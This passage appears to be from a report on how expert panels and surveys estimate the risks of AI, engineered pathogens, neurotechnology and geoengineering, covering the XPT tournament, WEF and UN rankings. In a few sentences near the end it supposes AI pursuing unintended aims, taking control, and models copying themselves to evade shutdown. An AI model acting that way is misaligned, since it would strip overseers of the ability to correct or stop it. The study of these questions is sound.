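| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

The method for combining the panel's estimates can decide a policy. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $93 billion using the mean, $17 billion using the geometric mean of odds and $10 billion using the median. A $50 billion precaution that removes the danger entirely is worth buying only if the assessor uses the mean.

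The mean is right if one of the five experts has the true probability and the assessor has no idea which. The expert at 40% then has a one in five chance of being correct, which contributes 8 percentage points to the mean. The median is safer if the assessor suspects that extreme answers are mistakes. The geometric mean of odds suits experts who hold different pieces of evidence. For rare events, it gives a tenfold disagreement the same weight however small the probabilities are, but a single answer of zero makes the result zero. The assessor can't use any of the three to find out whether the expert at 40% has noticed something the others missed, and has to talk to the experts instead.

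The results should include the spread of the panel's estimates alongside the mean or median. A confidence interval around the average is not a substitute, because it narrows as the panel grows even if the members disagree as much as before. Which average a study used also matters. The XPT organisers reported medians and the MIT-led team reported means, so their figures would not be comparable even if their definitions of catastrophe matched.

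### Weighting experts by performance

All of these methods treat the five experts as equals. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in the Netherlands that weights experts by how well they answer test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives three values: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.

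With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. The analyst compares those expected shares pᵢ with the actual shares sᵢ by calculating

2 × 20 × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and reads from a standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom) how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the calibration score. An expert whose true answers fall 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores about 0.83. One whose ranges are too narrow, so that they fall 4, 6, 6 and 4, scores about 0.006.

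The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which measures how informative their ranges are, since anyone can be calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Even if the overconfident expert's information score is twice as high, the calibrated expert gets about 99% of the weight. Many analysts also give zero weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a set minimum.

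This is a good way to correct for overconfidence if the test questions resemble the real one. For brain implants they easily can, because analysts could ask about infection rates in trials that the experts haven't seen. For solar geoengineering, they might ask how much a particular eruption cooled a particular region. There are no past AGIs to ask about. Analysts could ask about current AI instead, but weighting experts by their answers would assume that the people who understand current AI also understand its successors.

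### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) set out much of the thinking behind it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They wanted generalists and specialists to work together, and they wanted a way to reward forecasts that nobody will be able to check for decades.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI and 14 in biological risk. Everyone gave probabilities for the main risks to humanity and answered a selection of shorter-term questions. They first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they could revise their forecasts. The organisers then merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read the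 other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and their teammates voted on cash prizes for the most useful explanations.

These are the final medians for AI and for genetically engineered pathogens, as reported by Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, and by Williams:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that field |
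|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of people within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The figures for 2030 were far lower. The MIT-led team compared its own results with the median forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2030, which were 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among AI specialists.

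The experts and the superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long record, at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't gloomier about everything. The two groups differed most over AI. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, points out that the AI specialists' estimates of extinction were more spread out than those of either the superforecasters or the experts on other risks.

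The last two pathogen figures need more caution than the rest. The organisers feared that a debate about how to kill a tenth of humanity might give someone ideas for an attack, so they put those questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament and didn't ask respondents to explain their answers. Only seven biological-risk specialists completed the second survey, so their median is a single person's answer.

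The specialists' forecasts also seem inconsistent. They thought extinction from an engineered pathogen 100 times as likely as the superforecasters did. Yet their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, lower than the superforecasters'. They also expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory leaks. Williams suggests that one or both groups had failed to connect their overall estimates with the ways a disaster could happen, or that the specialists had another route in mind, such as a pathogen released by an AI. The specialists might also have expected most of the danger after 2050. We can't tell which explanation is right without written reasons for the forecasts.

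### How little the discussion changed

Before any discussion, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

Even that may overstate how far people persuaded one another. Superforecasters became less worried too, so they were moving away from the experts' view. Karger thinks the experts may have been reacting to news about AI safety. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggests that dropout may also explain the fall in the experts' median, since 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts left early, the median could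 fall without anybody changing their mind. The gap widened on extinction from engineered pathogens, where superforecasters' estimates fell about tenfold between the two surveys while the specialists' rose slightly.

Some of the arguments were unlikely to persuade anyone. Karger recalls that some experts based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and that superforecasters replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Participants complained that they were writing to a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply.

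Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer the less flattering explanation that participants were looking for support for what they already believed. If they had weighed the evidence impartially, they should have moved closer together over four months. Bias would hinder this most on questions so distant that no result could embarrass the forecaster. The participants most worried about AI did give extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens, so part of the disagreement was probably about how fragile the world is and had little to do with AI.

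The Forecasting Research Institute tried again under better conditions, bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI and who each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group ended up at a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement, but they expected even the best one to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

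The two groups agreed about more than those figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that one of a broader set of disasters would happen within the next 1,000 years. That set included AI halving the human population. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon disaster might follow powerful AI, and a government might not need to resolve that dispute to decide whether to fund safety research.

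### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

For the short-term questions, the organisers set aside money to pay accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. For the long-term ones, they also used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants more the closer they come to predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. The hope is that the surest way to predict a careful group's answer is to work out the right one. This was tested in a trial with 1,500 members of the public, using questions that could be checked. People rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right, and both groups did better than people with no reward.

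In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the best fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. This is weaker evidence for the low figures than it seems, partly because the best fifth was only five people. Superforecasters beat the experts at this task only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known. Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for repeating a mistake if the whole group shares it.

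### What the first results showed

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
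|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. The experts were less wrong each time, but the four tests were hardly independent, since all four results came from the same surprise, the rapid improvement of large language models.

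Forecasters made the opposite error about climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts, who had been closer on AI, were further off here. Panels evidently err in different directions on different technologies, so an assessor can't correct every forecast by adding a fixed margin for optimism or caution.

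Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, though it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

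Perhaps the most important result was that people who forecast the short-term questions well were no more and no less worried about the century than people who forecast them badly. The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term estimates to trust, but so far they can't.

### What short-term accuracy can show about the century

Short-term scores can show that a panel does worse than a trend line or makes a consistent error. The AI results are a good reason to distrust the dates the groups gave for an advanced AI system (2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters). Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so those dates are too old to quote as current expert opinion. LEAP, the Institute's newer panel on AI, avoids this problem by questioning its experts repeatedly.

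This doesn't mean that the superforecasters were also wrong about extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The assumption left most of the disagreement in place. The rest concerns questions that a mathematics benchmark doesn't test: whether AI will pursue aims that people did not intend, whether people will hand it control, and whether they could stop it.

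Waiting won't help much either. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is (p − x)² for a yes-or-no question, where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad gold medal, a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.955 and one of 8.6% scores 0.835, a difference of 0.12. If humanity survives to 2100, the experts' 3% for extinction from AI will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% will score 0.00001, a difference less than a hundredth as large. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

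Better short-term questions might narrow the problem. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change people's view of the long-term risk, and produced 75. Someone who thinks AI will always be easy to switch off, for example, should become more worried if models learn to copy themselves and evade shutdown. The sceptics in the 22-person study said that such a finding by an independent evaluator would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030.

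In the meantime, Karger advises running a calculation with each group's figures. If a policy is worthwhile at both 0.38% and 3%, the assessor doesn't need to know which group is right. If the answer changes, the assessor should say so and not assume that the truth lies between the two figures, because both groups may be wrong in the same direction.

### Why a liked technology seems safer

A further problem for a panel that judges both benefits and risks is that people who think an activity or technology very risky tend to think it not very useful, and vice versa. Earlier surveys had found this pattern. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit*, measured it in two ways and found it robust both times. It was linked to the person's overall opinion of the technology.

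That is surprising if people judge risks and benefits separately. Society tends to abandon things that are both dangerous and useless, so among the technologies that remain, the riskier ones should, if anything, be more useful.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested the idea that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by how they feel about it. If they do, the inverse relationship between the two judgments should be stronger when people have little time for analysis. In one experiment, participants rated the risks and benefits of a range of hazards, and the relationship was stronger among those under time pressure.

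A second experiment came closer to showing cause and effect. Each person read only that a technology such as nuclear power had high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although they had read nothing about risk. In a public deposit of the data, *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Finucane and Alhakami (2009) describe the hypothesis as confirmed.

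The participants were not experts, but Slovic and other colleagues later found the same inverse relationship in a survey of British toxicologists. Someone who finds autonomous weapons repellent may well underrate the benefit of the guns that protect a ship from missiles, and an enthusiast for gene drives may underrate the chance that one spreads too far.

A questionnaire with specific questions can reduce the effect. Members can answer "How risky is gene editing?" with a feeling more easily than "How many of the next 1,000 patients will develop cancer from the treatment within ten years?" They need time, and they should give separate reasons for each answer. An assessor can also randomly assign half the panel to judge the benefits and the other half to judge the risks. Members will still have feelings about the technology, but none of them can adjust one answer to fit the other.

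## Rating several technologies on one scale

In autumn 2016 the World Economic Forum asked 745 people to rate the benefits and harms of 12 emerging technologies, including AI and robotics, biotechnologies, neurotechnologies and geoengineering. Few risk surveys cover benefits, so this one is still worth reading ten years later.

The respondents were leaders from the Forum's network and members of the Institute of Risk Management. Nearly half worked in business. About 36% gave economics as their field and 16% technology, so few can have been specialists in more than one or two of the technologies they rated.

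Respondents to the survey in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2017* rated separately how likely each technology was to bring "significant benefits" and "severe negative consequences" within ten years, and said how confident they were in those two answers. The likelihood scale ran from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The Forum attached a probability to each point, from less than 5% for 1 to more than 95% for 7.

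The average across the 12 technologies was 5.6 for benefits and 3.8 for negative consequences. In *The Global Risks Report 2017*, the Forum equates these with a 55–75% chance of significant benefits and a 25–45% chance of severe harm. The conversion is rough, because the points on the scale cover unequal ranges of probability. Still, respondents were clearly optimistic, and on average they didn't think any of the 12 more likely to do severe harm than to bring significant benefits. These are the results for the four technologies that matter most here:

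| Technology | Likelihood of benefits | Likelihood of severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI and robotics | Above average | Highest of the 12 |
| Biotechnologies | Above average | Above average |
| Neurotechnologies | About average | About average |
| Geoengineering | Lowest of the 12 | Fourth highest |

Respondents tended to be least confident in their answers about the technologies they thought risky and not very useful. Geoengineering's poor result is therefore weaker evidence than its position suggests.

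Respondents also chose the three technologies most in need of better governance. More than 40% picked AI and robotics, and more than 40% picked biotechnologies. The Forum points out that governments already regulated biotechnology heavily and AI hardly at all, so the same answer could mean that the existing rules were inadequate or that there weren't any.

### Likelihood without size

The World Economic Forum's *What new technologies carry the biggest risks?*, an article about the survey, ranks the internet of things second for risk, behind only AI and robotics. This looks odd because it places internet-connected devices, such as kettles and heating systems, above both gene editing and geoengineering.

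This is probably because the Forum asked how likely harm was, not how large it would be. Suppose a respondent thinks connected gadgets have a 60% chance of exposing millions of people to fraud, and solar geoengineering has a 4% chance of causing a famine that kills 10 million. They would rate the gadgets about 5 and geoengineering 1, even though the expected toll from geoengineering is 400,000 deaths. Someone who thought the famine had a one-in-a-billion chance, and so an expected toll of 0.01 deaths, would also answer 1. The scale therefore could not reflect the risk of a rare catastrophe, which is what people fear most from several of these technologies.

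The ten-year limit caused a different problem. Anyone who expected AGI after 2026 had to leave it out, however dangerous they thought it would be. The limit might also explain why geoengineering came last for benefits, since respondents may have doubted that anyone would use it on a large scale by 2026. But a technology that nobody uses can't do much harm either, and they rated it fourth for harm. Some may have been thinking of a reckless early experiment. Others may have disliked the idea, and people tend to rate technologies they dislike as both less beneficial and more harmful.

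They may not all have had the same technology in mind. The report's results chapter describes geoengineering as removing carbon dioxide or managing solar radiation. Its appendix describes it more broadly, from reclaiming land to influencing the weather by seeding the atmosphere.

AGI and autonomous weapons both appear in the report, but respondents rated neither. A chapter on AI discusses a possible superintelligence whose aims conflict with human survival, and a security specialist warns in a box of an arms race in autonomous weapons. Respondents instead rated "artificial intelligence and robotics", a category whose definition mentions driverless cars and automated knowledge work. The Forum's article attributes the category's high harm score to fears about lost jobs and the choices a self-driving car might make in a crash, so the score should not be quoted as a verdict on AGI.

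The Forum asked about the size of the harm elsewhere in the same questionnaire, but only for the technologies as a group. One of its 30 "global risks" was "adverse consequences of technological advances", with AI, geoengineering and synthetic biology as the examples, and respondents rated its impact from minimal to catastrophic. They judged likelihood separately for each technology, and judging impact the same way would have let the Forum distinguish frequent minor harms from rare disasters.

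### Three ranks for AI in one survey

The table compares four technological risks from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). In August and September 2025, the Forum asked people how severe 33 global risks would be, but did not ask about benefits. It kept 1,302 responses, of which 1,105 included a severity rating for at least one risk. People rated each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. They also chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

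| Risk | Share choosing it as the likeliest crisis of 2026 | Severity rank over two years | Severity rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 4% (8th) | 30th | 5th |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | Under 1% | 33rd | 25th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 7% (5th) | 2nd | 4th |
| Cyber insecurity | 3% (9th) | 6th | 8th |

A journalist could correctly report from this survey that leaders rank AI 5th, 8th or 30th among the world's dangers. AI rises from 30th to 5th between the two horizons, the largest rise of any risk on the list.

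The gap between 8th and 30th comes from how the questions were asked. When everyone has to choose a single risk, a small group with a strong opinion can put AI near the top, and 4% of 1,302 is only about 52 people. The severity rank averages everyone's ratings, including those of people who gave AI a 1 or a 2.

The gap between 30th and 5th comes from the time horizon, but AI's rank also depends on what else is on the list. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents saw AI's harms as relatively distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. If the second explanation is right, AI's rank may understate how dangerous people think it is. A respondent who counts AI-generated propaganda as misinformation helps put misinformation in 2nd place without raising AI's rank. Autonomous weapons could similarly be counted under armed conflict.

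A risk can also fall in rank while its severity rating rises. Cyber insecurity falls from 6th over two years to 8th over ten because respondents expected other risks to worsen more. Of the 33 risks, they expected only geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of trade and finance as weapons, to become less severe. Frontier technologies had one of the largest increases in severity score but rose only eight places.

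It's also unclear what the severity ratings measure. The question asked for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk. A respondent who thought AI had a small chance of killing billions could reasonably have given it a 7, because the impact would be enormous, or a 2, because it probably wouldn't happen. The 2026 ratings therefore combine the size of the impact with an unknown amount of likelihood, whereas the 2016 survey measured only likelihood.

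The respondents were less pessimistic about technology in general than about the other four areas they judged, and 18% expected a calm or stable technological outlook over the next ten years. Perhaps some of them were thinking of the benefits, which they'd had no other opportunity to mention.

### What "frontier technologies" hides

In recent editions of its risk survey, the World Economic Forum has defined adverse outcomes of frontier technologies as intended or unintended harm from advances in them, with brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geoengineering and quantum computing as examples. For the 2026 survey, it renamed one cyber risk and otherwise kept the concept of each risk broadly the same. Three of the five technologies compared here (gene editing, brain-computer interfaces and geoengineering) therefore share a single entry in the ranking with quantum computing.

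Suppose a respondent would give somatic editing a 1, BCIs a 2, quantum computing a 3, gene drives a 5 and solar geoengineering a 6. Their single rating for frontier technologies might be the average, 3.4. It might also be 6, if they go by the worst technology in the category, or 3, if quantum computing has just been in the news. Neither the Forum nor a reader can tell which. In the 2026 report, the discussion of this category leads straight into quantum computing, which has its own chapter, so the category's 25th place may partly reflect worries about quantum computing. Biotechnology had a chapter in the 2025 report, but it has no separate score either.

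The category also combines harms of very different reach, although the survey defines severity by global effect. Respondents might give the group a low score because they think geoengineering is safe, because they don't expect anyone to try it, or because they are thinking mainly of infected brain implants. A regulator would want to respond differently in each case.

Changes to a category can look like changes in opinion. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) reports that in 2022 "adverse tech advances" ranked 8th among risks over the next ten years. Four years later, AI alone ranked 5th and frontier technologies ranked 25th. The Forum no longer asks about the same thing, so these ranks don't show whether concern about technology rose or fell. Worry about AI has probably increased a lot, but we can't tell how much from the ranks.

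### Importance, timing and preparedness in the UN surveys

For its first *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations (2024) gathered 1,111 usable survey responses from 136 countries between February and May 2024. The largest groups were risk experts and academics (436) and people from civil society organisations (387), while 83 respondents represented member states. Respondents rated 28 risks on two separate scales from 1 to 7, one for how likely each risk was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and the other for how severe the impact would be if it did.

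The UN combined the two ratings into an "importance" score. The scores look like products, which would make 49 the maximum. Inaction on climate change came first with 37.2. These are the results for the closest matches to the technologies compared here:

| Risk | Importance (rank) | Preparedness of international institutions, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Biorisks | 32.3 (11th) | 4.3 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 (17th) | 4.1 |
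| Geoengineering disasters | 27.5 (26th) | 4.1 |

Biorisks and AI are six places apart in the ranking, but their scores differ by only 1.3 points. If the scores are products, that's the difference between ratings of about 5.7 and about 5.6 on both scales.

Multiplying two seven-point ratings is also a poor substitute for multiplying a probability by a number of deaths. Suppose an event is almost certain to kill 100,000 people, and a respondent rates it 7 for likelihood and 4 for severity, for a score of 28. Another event has a 5% chance of killing a billion people and is rated 2 for likelihood and 7 for severity, for a score of 14. The second event scores half as high, but its expected toll of 50 million deaths is about 500 times as large. This happens because severity ratings only run from 1 to 7, while death tolls can differ by a factor of millions. The UN's score is therefore likely to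 understate the rare and enormous harms that are the main reason for worrying about AGI.

The definitions change the meaning of all three rows. The UN defines biorisks as outbreaks of disease among people, animals or plants, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. An engineered pathogen could cause such an outbreak, but the score does not measure the danger of editing a patient's blood cells. "AI and frontier technologies" means AI and related capabilities such as generative AI. Unlike the Forum's frontier category, the definition does not mention BCIs or geoengineering. The UN defines "geoengineering disasters" as the large-scale manipulation of the planet's processes to control climate or weather, without mentioning any harm. As a result, some respondents may have rated the chance of a disaster, and others the chance that anyone will try geoengineering.

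The scores of 27.5 for geoengineering disasters and 37.2 for inaction on climate change don't show that respondents would accept the first risk to avoid the second, because respondents never chose between them. Inaction, as the UN defines it, includes failing to cut emissions and failing to adapt, and solar geoengineering is neither an emissions cut nor a form of adaptation. A risk-risk comparison would require estimates of how much harm a particular geoengineering programme would prevent and how much it would cause.

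The UN also asked when each risk would have a significant effect on a large part of humanity. More respondents expected this soon from AI than from any other risk, with 42% choosing 2025 to 2031. New pandemics, which the UN lists separately from biorisks, came next with 41%. For geoengineering disasters, 25% chose 2032 to 2039 and 29% chose 2040 to 2050. But the options ran from "currently occurring" to "after 2050", without a "never", so people who thought a geoengineering disaster would probably never happen had no accurate answer to give. The UN also left out everyone who said they didn't know, so the 54% who expected such a disaster between 2032 and 2050 are a share of only those who chose a period.

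Each respondent judged preparedness for five randomly chosen risks, so each figure rests on at most about 200 people. They rated how well international institutions could spot a risk in advance, make it less likely, and limit the damage. On spotting risks, institutions scored 4.2 for AI and 4.1 for geoengineering, against an average of 4.7. Geoengineering was the only one of the 28 risks for which respondents rated institutions better at prevention than at spotting the risk. The difference was only 0.1, but it makes sense, because somebody has to decide to start geoengineering before it can cause a disaster, and governments might dissuade them.

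The United Nations repeated the survey in 2026 with 1,300 respondents in 155 countries. Concern about AI and frontier technologies had risen sharply, while biorisks and new pandemics had fallen further in perceived importance than any other risk. The UN links this fall to the time since Covid-19. If it is right, the ranking partly reflects what people remember, since time alone does not make an engineered pathogen less dangerous.

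On preparedness, AI now ranks 24th and geoengineering disasters 27th out of 28, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). In the first survey they ranked 21st and 22nd. The UN's second report states that the rankings "measure perceptions of risk", as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) notes, and the UN does not present them as measurements of the dangers themselves. Perceptions affect what governments fund, so the surveys are useful evidence of which dangers will get attention and perhaps which won't.

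### Asking for death tolls

A much older and cruder survey avoided several of these problems by asking for probabilities of specific outcomes. In July 2008 the organisers of a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford passed a questionnaire around the participants. It asked for their best guess at the chance that various causes would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or wipe out humanity before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the medians, including these:

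| Cause | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The order of the risks depends on the column, so no single ranking could express all the estimates. Participants judged a natural pandemic six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, equally likely to kill a billion, and a hundredth as likely to cause extinction. The three columns are in effect three points on Kaplan and Garrick's curve. The curve drops steeply for natural pandemics but is flat for AI from a billion deaths to extinction, which suggests that participants thought an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

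The survey's format is better than its data. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and advised treating it with caution. They do not say how many people answered, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Leaving those out could raise the median considerably. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the median is 5%, but if two more left the question blank because they thought the chance was zero, the true median is 2%.

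The list of causes is also dated. Participants rated weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) as likely as AI to cause extinction and more likely to kill a million people. The list didn't include BCIs or geoengineering. One of the listed events has probably happened, since Covid-19 has killed several million people and counts as a natural pandemic unless the virus came from a laboratory. But one result can't show whether 60% was a good estimate, and it can't be used to check the extinction estimates.

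Sandberg and Bostrom warn that unpacking bias also affects every survey of this kind. People tend to give a danger a higher total probability when they see its parts listed separately than when they judge it as a whole. If the Forum split frontier technologies into gene editing, BCIs, geoengineering and quantum computing, respondents could give more informative answers, but total worry would probably rise even if nobody had learned anything new. An assessor could test for this by giving half the panel the whole category and the other half the parts.

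### How to read a ranking

None of these surveys gives a separate rating to each of the five technologies.

| Technology | Forum, 2016 | Forum, 2026 | UN, 2024 | Oxford, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Not rated; "AI and robotics" only | Part of AI | Part of AI | "Superintelligent AI" |
| Autonomous weapons | Not rated | Could count under AI or armed conflict | Could count under AI or war | Could count under war |
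| Gene editing | Part of biotechnologies | Part of frontier technologies | Not rated | Only as engineered pandemics |
| BCIs | Part of neurotechnologies | Part of frontier technologies | Not rated | Not rated |
| Geoengineering | Rated, both kinds together | Part of frontier technologies | Rated, both kinds together | Not rated |

Before using a ranking like these, it's worth checking five things.

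- **What did the organisers bundle together?** The definition is often in an appendix and may not match the name. If it has changed since the last edition, the two ranks aren't comparable.
- **Which horizon did they use?** A low rank over two years may mean only that people expect the harm later.
- **Did they ask about likelihood, size or both?** If they combined the two, look for the separate ratings, because a common nuisance and a rare catastrophe can get the same score.
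- **Who answered?** Business leaders, diplomats and people at a conference on catastrophes will have different worries, and few of them will know all the technologies well.
- **Did they ask about benefits?** If not, the ranking may help a government decide what to monitor, but it can't show which technologies are worth having.

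## Weighing the benefits and dangers of AGI

People extrapolate most of the expected benefits and dangers of AGI from what weaker AI systems have done, and they have far more to extrapolate from than they did a year ago. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), ten days of work in November 2026 produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. AI systems also helped to prove that major classes in algebraic complexity theory are distinct, and to propose a framework for a quantum theory of gravity.

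### The evidence for the benefits

Mathematics provides the firmest evidence. A computer has checked every step of the Riemann proof, so nobody has to take the developer's word for it. The proof also came early. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI, includes 339 experts who answer new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. As VentureBeat points out, people still set the agenda for the November work, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of the results.

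Progress in other sciences may be slower than in mathematics, because few of them can check answers as quickly. Physicists will have to find and test a prediction that distinguishes the new gravity framework from its rivals. Checking answers in biology takes even longer. In November, OpenAI (2026) reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News. This is impressive for models not built for biology, but a protein that binds its target in a laboratory may still be toxic or do nothing for a patient.

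A simple formula shows how much the slow parts matter. If AI does a share f of a project s times faster, the project takes this fraction of its old time:

(1 − f) + f/s

Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven years to test. An AI that makes discovery 100 times faster would cut the total from ten years to just over seven. AGI might help more by choosing better candidates, though nobody has shown this yet. If one in five candidates passed testing instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs.

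The argument for economic growth is that AGI would be skilled labour that companies could copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable in the US Capitol where one speaker compared AGI to millions of programmers limited only by computing power. A company could then add staff as fast as it could buy chips. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because builders, planning officials and customers would still act at their old speed. The data on jobs so far also conflict.

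The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 LEAP's experts gave AI a 70% chance of being at least as important as electricity by 2040, including an 11% chance of being as important as the rise of humans. The scale they used measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad. When the Institute asked whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected a positive effect. Two-thirds of both groups thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

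The evidence is weakest for the claim that AGI would protect people from other dangers. Supporters hope it would help stop pandemics and climate change. The clearest example so far is AI finding security flaws for defenders to fix, but attackers can use the same ability.

### When AGI might arrive

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis said in 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He proposes a demanding test in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

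In November, Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave an earlier date. Digg reported that he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Very few people could have worked out general relativity, so a system could meet Legg's definition without being able to do that, and the two forecasts are compatible.

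Both men can see unreleased models, but Google has a commercial interest in their being right. Google has also acted on the forecast by launching an institute in September to study what should follow AGI, on the premise that AGI is close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

LEAP's definition is stricter in some ways. It requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost up to five times as much as the human labour, so AGI could exist by this definition before most employers had any reason to use it.

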